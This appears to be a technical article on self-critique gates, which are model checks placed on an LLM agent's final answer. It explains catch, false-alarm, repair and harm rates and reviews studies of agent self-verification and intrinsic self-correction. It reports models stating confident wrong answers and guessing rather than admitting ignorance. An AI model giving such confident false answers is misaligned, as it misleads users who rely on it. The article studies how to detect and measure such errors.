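# Self-critique gates on the final answers of LLM agents: what they catch, how to design them and what they cost

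## What a self-critique gate is, and which errors budgets miss

A self-critique gate checks an AI agent's final answer before the user sees it. A language model reads the answer and returns a verdict, and the software running the agent then releases the answer or holds it back. Developers commonly set budgets that limit the steps, tokens, time or money an agent may use. These stop an agent that runs too long, but they miss a false answer from an agent that finishes within its budget, which is the error a gate is meant to catch.

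### How an agent arrives at an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

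A model by itself only writes text. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request for a tool, the program carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model reads in the next round. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) formalizes this cycle. At every step, the agent receives a partial observation of its environment, updates its memory, reasons and chooses an action, and the outcome of that action feeds into the next step. The observation is partial because an agent that browses the web, for example, sees only the pages it opens.

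Developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the end of the loop with a software repair that takes four turns. A turn is one round in which the model responds. In the first three turns the model calls tools, and by the third it has edited the faulty file and all the tests pass. In the fourth it writes a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. The run ends because the model calls no tool in that turn, and the sentence is the final answer. The model therefore decides when the work is done, and in the basic loop nothing else checks the answer before the loop returns it.

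A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent on 90 research tasks. The runs averaged 33 steps and ranged from 2 to 156. The average trajectory was 8.2 million tokens long, and the longest was 60 million. No model's context window holds that much, so a person or machine checking such a run has to work from a summary or a selection.

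Suppose a user asks a research agent for the 2025 revenue of Norvane, a fictional pump maker. On its first turn, the agent searches the web. On its second, it opens the top result, a company directory that lists Norvane's annual revenue as $412 million. That figure comes from the 2024 accounts, but the year appears only in a footnote. On its third turn, the agent answers that Norvane's 2025 revenue was $412 million. It never opened Norvane's 2025 annual report, which gives the figure as $368 million.

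### What a budget measures

A budget is a cap on an agent's steps, tokens, time or money. All four appear in *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software. The caps in the table are example settings from that page, and the last column shows the invented Norvane run.

| Budget | What it counts | Example cap | Norvane run |
|---|---|---|---|
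| Steps | Responses from the model (turns) | 300 | 3 |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | 500,000 | 26,600 |
| Time | Minutes on the clock | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their price | $2.00 | 6 cents |

The token count is larger than the amount of text in the run because the model rereads the accumulated text on every turn. In the Norvane run, it reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 6,000 on the second and 18,000 on the third, for a total of 26,000. It writes 600 tokens. UK AISI uses $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens as example prices for one model. At those rates, without the discounts that providers give for repeated text, reading costs 5.2 cents and writing costs 0.6 cents.

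Each of these caps can take several forms. Inspect can count messages as well as turns, and can measure working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy server. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate spending limits for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day, plus a cap on tool calls. It also advises developers to enforce the limits outside the agent's own loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot cause the agent to bypass them. This is sound engineering for limiting costs. Anthropic likewise recommends a budget as a default for agents in production, since an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can otherwise keep the loop running for a long time.

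All of these quantities measure resources, so none of them depends on whether the annual report lists $412 million or $368 million. The Norvane run would have cost the same six cents if the directory had been up to date and the answer correct.

An agent run that exhausts its budget has probably failed, and the operator knows it. When an agent built with Anthropic's software reaches its cap on turns, the run ends with an error code and no final response. Inspect also ends the run early but scores whatever output exists at that point, and UK AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". A run that stays within its limits may also have failed, but the operator has no sign of it.

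Tighter caps would not help with Norvane. Only a cap below three turns would stop the wrong answer. A careful agent that opened the directory, noticed the year and went on to the annual report would need a fourth turn, so even a cap of three, which allows the wrong answer, would cut off the right one.

### Confident wrong answers

The Norvane answer is a confident wrong answer, which is a false answer stated without any sign of doubt, from a run that looks normal. The definition excludes signs of doubt and abnormal runs because either would prompt someone to look more closely.

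Other failures leave such cues. In a runaway loop, the agent repeats actions without getting closer to the goal. Arunkumar and colleagues list infinite loops among the field's open problems, and budgets deal with them well. A crash produces an error message. A malformed output, such as a report missing a required file, fails an automatic check. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation firm, describes such a check in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one of the firm's agent tests, the agent submits its work by listing the files it produced, and the software confirms that every path leads to a real file.

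An agent can also report its own failure. In the same test, the agent can also finish by calling a tool to abandon the task, with a brief reason, if it concludes that the task is impossible. Its instructions include a warning against using the tool to escape difficulty. A research agent would be doing something similar if it replied, "I found a figure of $412 million but could not confirm which year it covers." Its answer would be incomplete, but the user would know what to check.

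"Confident" here describes the wording of the answer, which can differ from the probability that the model assigns internally. Stated confidence is text that the model writes, either as a flat assertion or as an explicit number. One example is the confidence score that the standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam run by Artificial Analysis, requests along with an explanation and an answer. The internal probability is the number that the model computes for each candidate token before the software picks one. A model may write "certainly" before a figure that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives, or "I believe" before one that was far more probable than any other.

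A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. By its third turn, the Norvane agent has the directory page in its context, with $412 million printed on it. The model may well put nearly all its probability on "412" as the next token, because a text containing this page and this question would most likely continue that way. That probability is conditional on the page, which contains the mistake. A developer who could read the model's token probabilities might therefore see no sign of uncertainty.

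### How common such errors are

Wan and colleagues, who measured the long trajectories described above, also classified the errors in them. They ran Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an open-source research agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 90 tasks from WebAggregatorQA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse, combine evidence from several places and reason over it. The agent got slightly fewer than half of them right. Two annotators independently compared each failed run with the human's worked solution that comes with each question, and noted every concrete mistake, such as missing a crucial piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. Their merged lists contained 555 error points, which they sorted into five classes and thirteen subclasses.

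The largest class was errors in finding sources, where the agent consulted the wrong evidence or relied on generic searches. Reasoning errors came second and included premature conclusions, misinterpretations, and invented or overconfident claims. The three smaller classes were misunderstanding the problem, errors in carrying out actions, and reaching the maximum number of steps. A budget detects only the last of these five classes. Wan and colleagues observe that failures in the three smaller classes often grew out of early mistakes that led to long, unproductive runs, so some of the runs that reached the step limit may have gone wrong at the same point as the Norvane run, with a bad source. Their example of a typical failure is very similar to that run. An agent has to identify a researcher's earliest publication, relies on incomplete secondary sources, and returns an inaccurate result.

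A correct-to-incorrect ratio of 0.96 over 90 tasks means about 46 runs failed, so failed runs averaged about twelve error points each. The classes show how often each kind of mistake occurred, but not which mistake caused a run to fail. The annotators looked only at failures, so we don't know how many successful runs contained similar mistakes and recovered. On average, 63 percent of one annotator's points overlapped with the other's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old, and a current model would surely fail fewer of these tasks. The ordering of the classes has probably changed less than the failure rate, since a research agent still has to find the right document first.

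The taxonomy does not record how the wrong answers were worded. On the tendency to answer when an admission of ignorance would be right, there is more recent evidence from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis runs. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without tools. Another model compares each response with the known answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. From these grades comes a figure that the firm terms the hallucination rate, defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

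hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A rate of 50 percent therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent of the questions right and had a rate of 11 percent. Out of every 100 questions, it did not answer 42 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 11 percent of those 42, which is between four and five.

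| Model and reasoning setting | Published | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | November 2026 | 59% | 12 or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | October 2026 | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% | about 2 |

The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three come from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column is calculated from the published scores. For Claude Opus 5.5, the calculation uses the benchmark's net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. A net score of 48 and a rate of 50 percent imply that the model got about 65 percent of the questions right and 17 percent wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answers fewer questions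 correctly than Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the accuracy ranking with 79 percent. It therefore fails to answer at least 21 questions in 100 correctly, and at its rate of 59 percent, it gives wrong answers to at least a little over 12 of them.

By this measure, two of the strongest models available gave wrong answers to at least half of the questions they did not answer correctly. Differences between models show that a lack of knowledge does not always lead to guessing. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon (48 percent against 58) but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. The rate also varies with the reasoning setting. In the current ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4 percent on medium and 11 percent on high. A low rate does not show that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8 percent,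 and a model that declined every question would score zero.

The way developers grade their models probably explains part of this. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests that reward correct answers but don't penalize wrong ones favor models that attempt every question, and give labs a reason to train them that way. The tendency can change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on the older version of the question set fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

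None of these figures is an error rate for agents. An agent with a search engine could look up many of the facts that the benchmark requires a model to recall, and the Norvane agent, which did look, went wrong for a different reason. The four grades also ignore tone, so a false answer with a "probably" in it presumably counts as incorrect, just as a flat assertion does. The benchmark does add evidence to the taxonomy about the last stage of a run. If the search has failed to find the right document, many current models are quite likely to answer anyway.

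### The gate

Since the agent's own stopping point is where a confident wrong answer gets out, that is where a gate goes. In outline:

```
draft    = run_agent(task)            # the usual loop, inside its budgets
critique = critic(task, draft)        # an extra model call
verdict  = pass_or_reject(critique)
if verdict == "pass": return draft
else: act_on(critique)                # revise, start again, decline, or ask a person
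```

The first line is the original agent. In the second, a model call receives at least the task and the draft answer, and possibly some of the trajectory or the sources, and writes a critique. The third line reduces the critique to a decision. The fourth and fifth lines make this a gate, because they keep a rejected draft from reaching the user unchanged. If the program only logged the critique or attached it to the answer as a comment, the user would still receive the $412 million figure.

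In self-critique, the critic may be the same model as the agent, called again with different instructions, or a second model, perhaps from another company. Using a second model is "self-critique" only in the loose sense that the system as a whole checks its own output before any person does. Even when the agent and critic are the same model, the critic can work in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the agent's conversation or reasoning.

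The idea goes back to three methods from 2023. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own output. In Reflexion, an agent writes down a lesson after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. In CRITIC, a model uses external tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter, to check its output before correcting it.

Several other checks resemble a gate. A format check is ordinary code that inspects the form of an answer, like the test for real file paths mentioned earlier. It takes almost no compute, but it would pass "$412 million" whether or not the figure is correct. A test suite checks whether the work does what it should. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks for agents, a task counts as solved only if all its tests pass. Where good tests exist, they usually check work better than a language model does. But someone has to write them in advance,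 knowing how a correct result behaves, and nobody can write a test for Norvane's revenue without first looking it up. Gates are most useful for answers like this, whose correctness no existing program can determine.

Mid-run reflection is harder to tell apart from a gate, because both involve a model commenting on a model's work. Arunkumar and colleagues describe reflection as a way for agents to criticise and refine their plans before they act. It happens inside the loop and adds text to the agent's context. The agent may follow that text or drift from it, and can finish at any time. A gate runs after the agent has finished, and the surrounding program enforces the verdict.

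A reward model also judges answers, but it does so during training, and its scores are used to adjust the parameters of the model being trained so that future answers improve. A gate acts on one answer at a time after training and leaves the model unchanged. The same judge can in principle do both. Wan and colleagues present a verifier that breaks the checking of an answer into small questions. They describe it in terms of rewards, although in their main experiments it judges finished answers and sends feedback to the agent.

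In the Norvane case, a critic given the question, the draft and the directory page can detect the error, because the question is about 2025 and the note at the foot of the page gives the year as 2024. A critic given only the question and the draft has much less evidence, because nothing in the sentence about $412 million looks wrong. A critic may also reject a correct figure, so judging a gate requires both its catch rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) and its false-alarm rate (the share of right answers it rejects).

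## How to measure whether a gate helps

Making a gate stricter tends to raise both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. A critic that rejected every answer would catch every error but also reject every correct answer. To find out whether a gate does more good than harm, a developer needs a set of the agent's answers already marked right or wrong. Running the critic on them sorts them into four groups: wrong answers rejected, wrong answers passed, right answers rejected and right answers passed.

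| | Critic passes the answer | Critic rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Correct pass: p(1 − f) | False alarm: pf |
| Wrong answer | Missed error: (1 − p)(1 − c) | Caught error: (1 − p)c |

Here p is the base accuracy (the share of answers that are right before any gate), c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The four shares add up to 1. The answer of $412 million for Norvane belongs in the bottom row, on the right if the critic flags the year and on the left otherwise.

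### Accuracy after one revision

Suppose the program sends each rejected answer back to the agent once, with the critique, and returns the agent's next answer. The gate's effect then also depends on the repair rate r, which is the share of rejected wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate h, which is the share of rejected right answers that revision makes wrong.

Right answers now come from three of the four groups. All the correct passes stay right, which gives p(1 − f). Of the false alarms, pf(1 − h) survive revision. Of the caught errors, revision repairs (1 − p)cr. The first two terms combine into p(1 − fh), so

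accuracy after one revision = p(1 − fh) + (1 − p)cr

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)cr − pfh. The gate raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it breaks, which means (1 − p)cr must be greater than pfh. Missed errors don't affect this change, because those answers would also be wrong without the gate.

This identity follows from counting answers and assumes nothing about how models behave. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity, treating cr and fh each as a single rate, and shows that the step raises accuracy only if the ratio of cr to fh exceeds p/(1 − p). That threshold is 3 when the agent is right 75 percent of the time and 19 when it is right 95 percent of the time. At 95 percent, a step that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

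For example, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly available models reconsider their own answers without new evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B first answered 2,921 of 3,270 questions correctly. Revision corrected 35 percent of its wrong answers and made only 5.4 percent of its right answers wrong, but accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. Because right answers initially outnumbered wrong ones by more than eight to one, revision introduced 159 errors and corrected only 122.

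A developer who records only accuracy before and after a review can't tell how many answers it repaired and how many it broke. Reitich illustrates this with results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school maths problems, but only 183 after reviewing its own work. The review could have repaired nothing and broken eight right answers, or repaired all nine errors and broken seventeen right answers. It would be useless in the first case, but in the second it would need only to stop changing right answers. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to record each answer before and after the review.

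A low cr is also ambiguous, since the critic may be missing errors or the agent may be failing to fix them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separates the two by telling a model that its previous answer is incorrect. The model then doesn't have to detect the error, so any remaining failure is a failure to fix it. In that experiment, the share of wrong answers that models fixed varied considerably between models.

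A selective gate also has to beat the simpler policy of revising every answer. Zhang tested gates that used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to ask for a revision. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, such a gate raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17.4 percent to 43.6 percent, but revising every answer would have raised it to 43.0 percent.

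### How far to trust a pass

If the program withholds rejected answers, what matters is how often the released ones are right. This is the pass reliability, the number of correct passes divided by the number of all passes:

pass reliability = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The same formula is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to (1 − p). A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − f)/(1 − c), where f is the critic's false-alarm rate and c is its catch rate. If a critic passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, a pass triples the odds. For an agent that is right half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so a passed answer is right 75 percent of the time. For an agent that is right one time in ten, the same critic raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so a passed answer is right only 25 percent of the time.

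In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as pass reliability minus base accuracy. It estimates the improvement from a program that discards rejected answers and has the model retry until one passes. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of a solver with a verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore estimate verifier gain from one round of verdicts, without running the retries. The estimate assumes that the model has some chance of solving each problem, because otherwise retries only give wrong answers more chances to pass.

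### Why a critic's accuracy misleads

When most answers are already correct, the share of a critic's verdicts that are correct is a poor measure of whether the gate helps. That share is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c, and when p is close to 1 the first term makes up nearly all of it. A critic that passes every answer has an accuracy of p even though it catches no errors.

In *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), language models graded individual steps in mathematical solutions. Human experts had marked 91.6 percent of the steps as sound, so a grader that approved every step would have scored 91.6 percent. GPT-5-mini found some of the errors but scored 79.0 percent. After the researchers told it how it was being too strict, it scored 85.7 percent, still lower than if it had approved every step. A gate on final answers can likewise catch errors and still score lower than one that approves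 everything.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two judges at Meta. Each judge checked 1,000 items for safety violations, and 83 of the items contained one. The last row of the table applies the pass-reliability formula to the judges' counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
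| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Pass reliability | 97.5% | 95.9% |

Judge B has higher accuracy, even though it misses almost twice as many violations. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of c and (1 − f), because it does not change with the share of violations in the test set. Their argument is convincing for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave.

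It doesn't carry over directly to a gate, which acts on every verdict. Judge A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms. If every rejection led to a revision, and both judges had the same repair and harm rates, Judge A would be better only if the harm rate were less than a quarter of the repair rate. A developer can't choose between the judges from balanced accuracy alone, because it gives c and f equal weight whatever the base accuracy is. The developer needs c and f separately, along with p.

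### How well agents check their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of these rates for current agents. They ran ten models as agents, three times each, on the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench2.1. All ten used the same simple software, which gives the model a terminal but does not tell it to check its work.

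Such a study is difficult because an agent checks and changes its work many times before it finishes. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the first complete solution in each run, the earliest point at which the agent could have submitted something. Three language models read each trajectory, marked that point and classified the first round of checks after it as exposing an error, finding none or giving no usable result. To learn whether the solution was right, the researchers started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's recorded commands up to the marked point and ran the benchmark's official tests. 98 percent of the attempted replays gave a valid result.

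In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its first complete solution failed the official tests, which the agent never saw. The agent then compiled the proof, got an error message, corrected the faulty step and compiled it again successfully. This counts as a caught and repaired error.

| Measure | Average of ten agents | Range |
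|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were right (p) | 31.93% | 12–49% |
| Runs in which the agent checked its solution | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions detected (c) | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Right solutions that passed | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Passed solutions that were right (pass reliability) | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors repaired (r) | 49.36% | 24–76% |
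| Final solutions that were right | 57.34% | 27–79% |

The agents almost always checked their work, but they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the errors they found.

When a check signaled an error, it was right 92.65 percent of the time, yet only 51.52 percent of the solutions that passed were correct. The two figures differ because about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. Most rejections were therefore bound to be correct, and nearly as many wrong solutions passed as correct ones. A pass still raised the chance that a solution was correct from about 32 percent to about 52 percent.

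These are checks that an agent made in its own session, with tools such as compilers and test scripts. They didn't come from a separate critic call, and no surrounding program enforced them. A gate at the end of these runs would instead have checked the final solutions, 57 percent of which were right, for errors that remained after the agent's own checks.

Luo and colleagues classified only the first round of checks, so the 61.43 percent figure leaves out errors that the agents noticed later. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, but errors caught in the first round account for only 18 or 19 of those points, calculated as (1 − p)cr for each agent. Most of the remainder presumably came from errors that the agent passed at first and fixed later. Some of the first solutions are also probably marked in the wrong place. On 20 hand-checked trajectories,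 the three models that did the labeling were right between 77 and 87 percent of the time, though a majority vote among them should do better.

Luo and colleagues also report that repair rate and final accuracy were very strongly correlated across the ten agents (0.98). Stronger models are better both at fixing errors and at solving tasks in the first place, which would produce much of this correlation, so it doesn't show that repair is all that matters. Their training experiment provides better evidence. They trained three smaller models on a stronger model's demonstrations of how to check and repair the smaller models' solutions, and final accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points. Slightly more of the average improvement came after the first complete solution than before it.

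### The same rates with a better agent

Many developers would not deploy an agent that is right only a third of the time, but the formulas also show what would happen if the agent were right 90 percent of the time and the gate's rates stayed the same. The table uses c = 0.61, r = 0.49 and f = 0.0975. Here, f is the share of right solutions that did not pass, including a few whose checks gave no usable result. The first column uses a base accuracy of 0.31, found by solving the pass-reliability formula with the averages.

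| Per 1,000 answers | p = 0.31 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 280 | 812 |
| Wrong answers passed | 269 | 39 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 421 | 61 |
| Right answers rejected | 30 | 88 |
| Pass reliability | 51% | 95% |
| Rejections that hit right answers | 7% | 59% |

With the better agent, a pass becomes quite trustworthy, but about 59 percent of the answers the gate rejects are right, because the agent gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

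Revision would help the weaker agent at any harm rate, because it would repair about 206 answers and break at most 30. With the better agent, it would repair about 30 answers and put 88 right ones at risk, so it would raise accuracy only if the harm rate stayed below about 34 percent. Even with no harm, accuracy would rise only from 90 to 93 percent, and at a harm rate of 20 percent it would reach about 91 percent. The ten-agent averages do not include a harm rate, so the study doesn't show whether such a gate would raise or lower the better agent's accuracy.

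The program could instead withhold rejected answers. That would hold back about 15 percent of all answers, 88 of them right and 61 wrong, and the error rate among the answers it still gives would fall from 10 percent to about 4.6 percent. Leaving aside the cost of the extra call, withholding is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This is probably true of a company's revenue in an investment report but probably not of a film recommendation.

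### Whether the rates carry over

The calculation changes p and holds the other rates fixed, but those rates probably change with p. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time has already avoided the easy mistakes. Its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect and repair, so both c and r could fall.

The results for individual agents in Luo and colleagues' study support half of this. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got 12 percent of first solutions right and detected 70 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 got 49 percent right and detected 50 percent of the wrong ones. The repair rate, however, rose from 24 percent for Qwen3.5-9B to 75 percent for GPT-5.5, which is unsurprising because the stronger model also did the repairing. This comparison therefore gives little evidence about how the repair rate changes when the same model has only its hardest errors left.

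In that comparison the checker changes along with the agent. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the checker fixed and varied the model that produced the answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

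These models are from 2024 and 2025. Current critics are surely better, but so are the agents they check. A catch rate of 17 percent would make the gate in the example nearly worthless. With base accuracy at 90 percent, pass reliability would be 90.7 percent, and revision would help only if the harm rate stayed below about 9 percent. Even with no false alarms, pass reliability would be only 91.6 percent.

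The false-alarm rate can shift too. Zhou and colleagues found that critics rejected right answers more often on harder problems. A critic often works out its own solution for comparison, and that solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. Such shifts can make old measurements poor predictors of new results. In Reitich's tests, rates averaged over arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels predicted accuracy well on the same mixture, but the predictions were off by an average of 7 points on sets containing only one level. Measuring the rates separately for each level roughly halved that error.

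A developer therefore has to measure the rates on the tasks the agent will face and on the agent's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a critic can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones an agent tends to make. Planting mistakes in right answers, or using wrong answers from another model, is easier but can make the catch rate look too high.

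Measuring the catch rate of a gate on an accurate agent requires marking many answers, because few of them are wrong. If the agent's base accuracy is 90 percent, a developer who marks 1,000 answers finds only about 100 wrong ones. A measured catch rate of 61 percent on those 100 errors has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 200 marked answers and 20 errors, the margin is about 21 points, which is too wide to distinguish a critic that catches most errors from one that misses most of them.

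## Asking a model to reconsider its own answer

The cheapest gate is one more message in the agent's own conversation. After the agent answers, the program asks the same model to review the answer and keep or change it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new evidence, such as search results or test output, and no hint about whether its answer was right. The critique and revision often come in a single reply, so experiments of this kind tend to report two rates that cover both steps together: the share of wrong answers the review corrects (cr) and the share of right answers it makes wrong (fh).

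### The argument against it

There is a simple argument that such a review should fail. A model gives a wrong answer because it learned something false in training or because of a weakness in how it reasons. The review draws on the same training and the same text, so whatever made the wrong answer look right the first time should do so again, and the model should approve it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct an answer didn't give the correct one at once.

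The Norvane agent fits the argument quite well. The model could find the mistake during a review because the directory page and its footnote would still be in context, but the footnote was also in context when the model wrote the answer.

Other errors come from random sampling. The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and one unlikely token early in a calculation can make the rest wrong. Voting gives an idea of how common such errors are. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solve the 1,319 maths problems in GSM8K several times and took the most frequent answer to each. The model got 76.7 percent right with a single attempt and 88.2 percent with a vote over nine attempts, which removed about half of the errors. Voting could correct an error only where the right answer came up more often than any wrong one. A review might catch these errors too,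 but so would running the agent again and comparing the answers.

The argument also assumes that judging an answer is the same task as producing one. A person who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognize that Sydney is wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar ability.

### How well a model detects its own errors

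Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They told it to answer without reasoning and to state its confidence. The software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause errors. A new prompt then showed the model the question and its answer and asked it to judge the answer with Y or N. A final prompt asked what it believed the correct answer was. This differs slightly from a review in the same conversation, but the new prompt left little out because the first answer came without reasoning.

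Gemma approved most of its wrong answers (68 percent), as expected from the argument, but it approved 98 percent of its right ones. Its catch rate was therefore 32 percent and its false-alarm rate 2 percent. Its first answers were right 75.5 percent of the time, and the answers it approved were right about 82 percent of the time.

Signal detection theory splits a judge's performance into two numbers, sensitivity and bias:

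d′ = z(A) − z(B)

c = −½ [z(A) + z(B)]

Here A is the share of right answers that the judge approves, B is the share of wrong answers that it approves, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. (This c is the theory's symbol, not the catch rate.) A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell right from wrong, and a negative c means it is biased towards approval. Gemma had a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, so it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well but had a strong bias towards approval. In principle, a developer could offset the bias by reading the probabilities of Y and N and rejecting any answer for which Y was not nearly certain, but this would cause more false alarms.

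Gemma's verdicts drew on more than the probabilities that had produced its answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested how well various signals predicted which of its wrong answers the model would reject, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answer's token probabilities scored 0.48, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.74. A simple classifier scored 0.96 using the model's internal activations at the line break right after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request for a verdict. When the researchers blanked out the answer, the model lost nearly all its ability to detect errors. Restoring only the activations at that line break brought back about 74 percent of that ability. The same pattern appeared in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

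A review therefore draws on the same stored knowledge as the answer but uses it differently. Kumaran and colleagues describe the review as checking how well the finished answer fits the question. Such a check should be weakest when a wrong answer fits well. To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three wrong answers of decreasing plausibility for each of 1,929 of the questions, and Gemma judged these alongside its own answer.

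| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| A plausible alternative | 31% |
| On the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| From an unrelated field | 2% |

In every condition, Gemma approved at least 97 percent of the right answers it saw. Its approval of wrong answers rose from 31 percent for the most plausible planted answers to 59 percent for its own errors, but this probably overstates the effect of plausibility because the two groups cover different questions. Gemma's own errors came only from questions where its knowledge had failed, whereas it knew the answer to most of the questions for which GPT-4o wrote alternatives. The three planted answers can be compared more fairly because they belong to the same questions, and among them approval clearly rises with plausibility. Testing with planted errors also overstates how well this critic works, since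 it caught between 69 and 98 percent of them but 41 percent of its own errors.

After the last prompt, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 percent to 79.2 percent. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Some of the gain may have come from reasoning, which the first prompt forbade but the final replies often contained. Gemma also replaced 27 percent of the wrong answers it had just approved. These made up 38 percent of all the wrong answers it changed, and a gate that followed its verdicts would have returned them unchanged.

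Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may already use this internal signal to detect errors and backtrack while they work. If they are right, most errors left in these models' final answers are ones the signal did not flag, and a final review would find fewer errors than it did with Gemma.

### Why the early gains disappeared

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again in light of the review. GPT-3.5 answered all of GSM8K and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each, and Reitich's illustration used its GSM8K results.

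| | First answer | Review, with correct answers used to decide when to stop | One review, no labels | Two reviews, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

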